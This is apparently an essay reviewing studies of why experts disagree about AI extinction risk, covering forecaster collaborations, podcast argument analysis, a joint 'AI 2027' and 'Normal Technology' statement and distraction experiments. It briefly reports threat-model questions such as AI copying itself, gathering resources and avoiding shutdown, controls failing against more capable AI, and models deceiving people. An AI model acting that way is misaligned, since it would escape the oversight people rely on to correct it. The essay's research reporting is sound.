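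So in April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 people who worried about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried group were AI safety researchers and other specialists, and the search for them began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction below 1%.

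The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They also forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population under a million or the world economy under a trillion dollars a year.

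| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, but little of that was due to the conversations. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly changed their forecasts.

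Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. To illustrate how informative a good question was for many participants, they describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and might rise to 3.4% if the answer is yes or fall to 0.4% if it is no. Even after a yes, she would still be far below the worried group.

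The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outdo people in nearly all economically important mental work. The worried group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

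Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

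The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, which made this a hard test of conversation. People with milder opinions might move more. The sceptics' forecasts deserve less trust now than they did in 2023. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. That is a reason to doubt the sceptics' date of 2450, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for than anything they had seen in 2023, so it would be worth asking them the same questions again.

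Some people on opposite sides could agree on policy without agreeing on the probability of disaster. The median sceptic saw a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century, while the median in the worried group was 32%. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them means about 50 million deaths on average. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such a disaster should lead to the same policy, because both are far too high.

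People who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk on his book, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

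Newcomers and experts had given similar answers before the event, so the discussion created a gap between them. The number of experts was too small to prove much. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and no comparison group heard a different speaker. An equally skilful sceptic might have moved the newcomers the other way.

### Which steps they dispute

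Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026, classifying each step as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

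The table compares, for extinction and for jobs, each kind of step's share of the disagreements with its share of the steps. The two shares would match if people disagreed equally about every kind of step. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Kind of step | Extinction: share of steps | Extinction: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of steps | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
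| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. In separate interviews, LeCun says he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single fault.

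Arguments about AI companions may depend more on values than arguments on other subjects do. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, thinks conversation with an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from a machine is worth as much as comfort from a person. Value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements about AI companions, though Koçak and colleagues had too few arguments to be sure that this share was unusually high.

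Podcast guests are not a representative sample of any group. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements and may have missed some conflicts. But the result agrees with what Rosenberg and colleagues found by a different method, and it fits the quarrel between Andreessen and MIRI.

In principle, this is good news, because evidence can settle a forecast but not a dispute over values. But if answering the best question that can be resolved by 2030 closes only a twentieth of the gap between the two sides, most of the evidence will arrive after governments have had to decide.

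### Eleven points of agreement

In November 2025 two groups with very different forecasts published a list of what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Narayanan and Kapoor had written "AI as Normal Technology". The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they rewrote until it represented all their views.

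They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agreed that:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
- Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.
- AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities.
- In 2029 it may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived.
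- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave in line with human values.
- Today's AI should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits.
- Governments need more technical expertise.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
- A secret burst of rapid self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

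The remaining differences are large. The three people who wrote "AI 2027" gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because they think developing strong AGI would require slow feedback from the real world, not just laboratory work. They also think people can control AI by other means even if its values are imperfect. "AI 2027" expects those controls to fail once AI becomes much more capable than its supervisors.

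Some of them had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The lack of strong disagreement makes cooperation easier now. It also means both theories predict much the same world for several years, so neither side will soon be proved wrong.

Agreement doesn't make a forecast right. They all thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet in March 2026 Kestin and Soares could already point to novel AI contributions to theoretical physics.

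A legislator could take several measures from the list, and California and Illinois have already passed similar ones. But the list won't help her decide whether to pause AI development, which Lifland now wants and Narayanan and Kapoor don't.

Someone weighing the two forecasts shouldn't expect to find the answer halfway between them. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the two positions rest on different ideas about how technology changes society, so combining parts of each may lead to contradictions. They add that if their own view is wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole.

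### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If ethics researchers are right that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, the two camps have conflicting interests that a more civil debate won't remove. The journal *Nature* made the same charge in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

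*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets the argument out step by step. The first premise is that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

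They find little support for either premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and it would also explain the rise in fear. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger could increase attention to others.

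Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check these points. The California example is out of date, because the state has since passed a law on catastrophic risks. This fits the idea that legislators can deal with both problems, though it doesn't show which other bills they had no time for. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. An engineer who spends a month removing biased text from a model's training data can't spend the same month testing whether the model deceives people.

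*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how such narratives affect the public. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one style so that only the subject differed.

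Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the increase in the third experiment was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones.

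In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, those who had read about extinction rated it 0.11 points higher, so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers forget about biased software. But they measure opinions shortly after people have read a few headlines, and Sarah Myers West's complaint was about regulation. Testing her complaint would require counting hearings, grants or investigations before and after extinction became a popular subject.

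Campaigners who fear extinction also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have not kept people mobilised for long, and that concern about AI rises when messages are about job losses, relationships and mental health.

Among researchers, neglect seems to be more common than hostility. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field. Only 32 papers confronted the other side, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems. Most of this neglect is harmless, since a paper on fair lending, for example, does not need to discuss superintelligence. But both fields work on some of the same problems, such as making AI systems more transparent,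 and may be repeating each other's work.

### Remedies

Bristow and colleagues, who described the stereotypes of the two camps, also suggest five ways to improve relations. People have already tried most of them in the AI debate, with mixed results.

Their proposal to test disputed claims has the longest record, which includes the institute's eight-week project, the experiments on distraction, and attempts to measure whether AI makes bioterrorism easier. Scientists in other fields have also worked with their opponents to test disputed claims. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely gave up their original theories but often came to understand the problem better. AI researchers will probably settle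 less this way, because opponents in those disputes could usually run an experiment together, and nobody can safely do that with a superintelligence.

The format of the exchange matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor read Scott Alexander's written reply to their essay several times and still couldn't work out where they disagreed with him. They had more success with eight to ten moderated conversations. Participants could edit these before publication, so nobody was afraid to ask a stupid question.

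Broad collaborations between the two camps have produced joint letters. One asked the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, which it later did, though other people had asked for the same thing. Sharing a conference has been harder. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts about the meetings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body meant to unite the two fields. The experts liked the idea and thought the camps had the same goals. But one said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempts to build bridges "didn't quite work this year".

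A surprising validator is a person who agrees with the other side when her own side doesn't expect it. An ethics researcher might admit that some of the excitement about AI is justified, or a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss algorithmic bias. Jack Shanahan did something similar when he endorsed a book whose forecast he doubted. The case for using surprising validators comes mostly from research on political conflict. Bristow and colleagues give examples from AI but don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers could easily test the idea by showing people the same warning, once under Hinton's name and once under LeCun's.

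They also recommend asking the public. OpenAI has paid for experiments in making decisions about AI democratically, and Meta announced a public forum on the subject. In both cases the company could ignore what people said, so these exercises are weak evidence that public input can change what a company builds.

Their last proposal is to give different concerns to different departments, so that one office investigates biased hiring software while another tests frontier models. The European Union's law already separates those duties. The proposal doesn't require anyone to change their forecast, which is an advantage, since 22 people barely changed theirs after eight weeks of discussion. But the forecasts will still matter when somebody has to divide the budget between the two offices.
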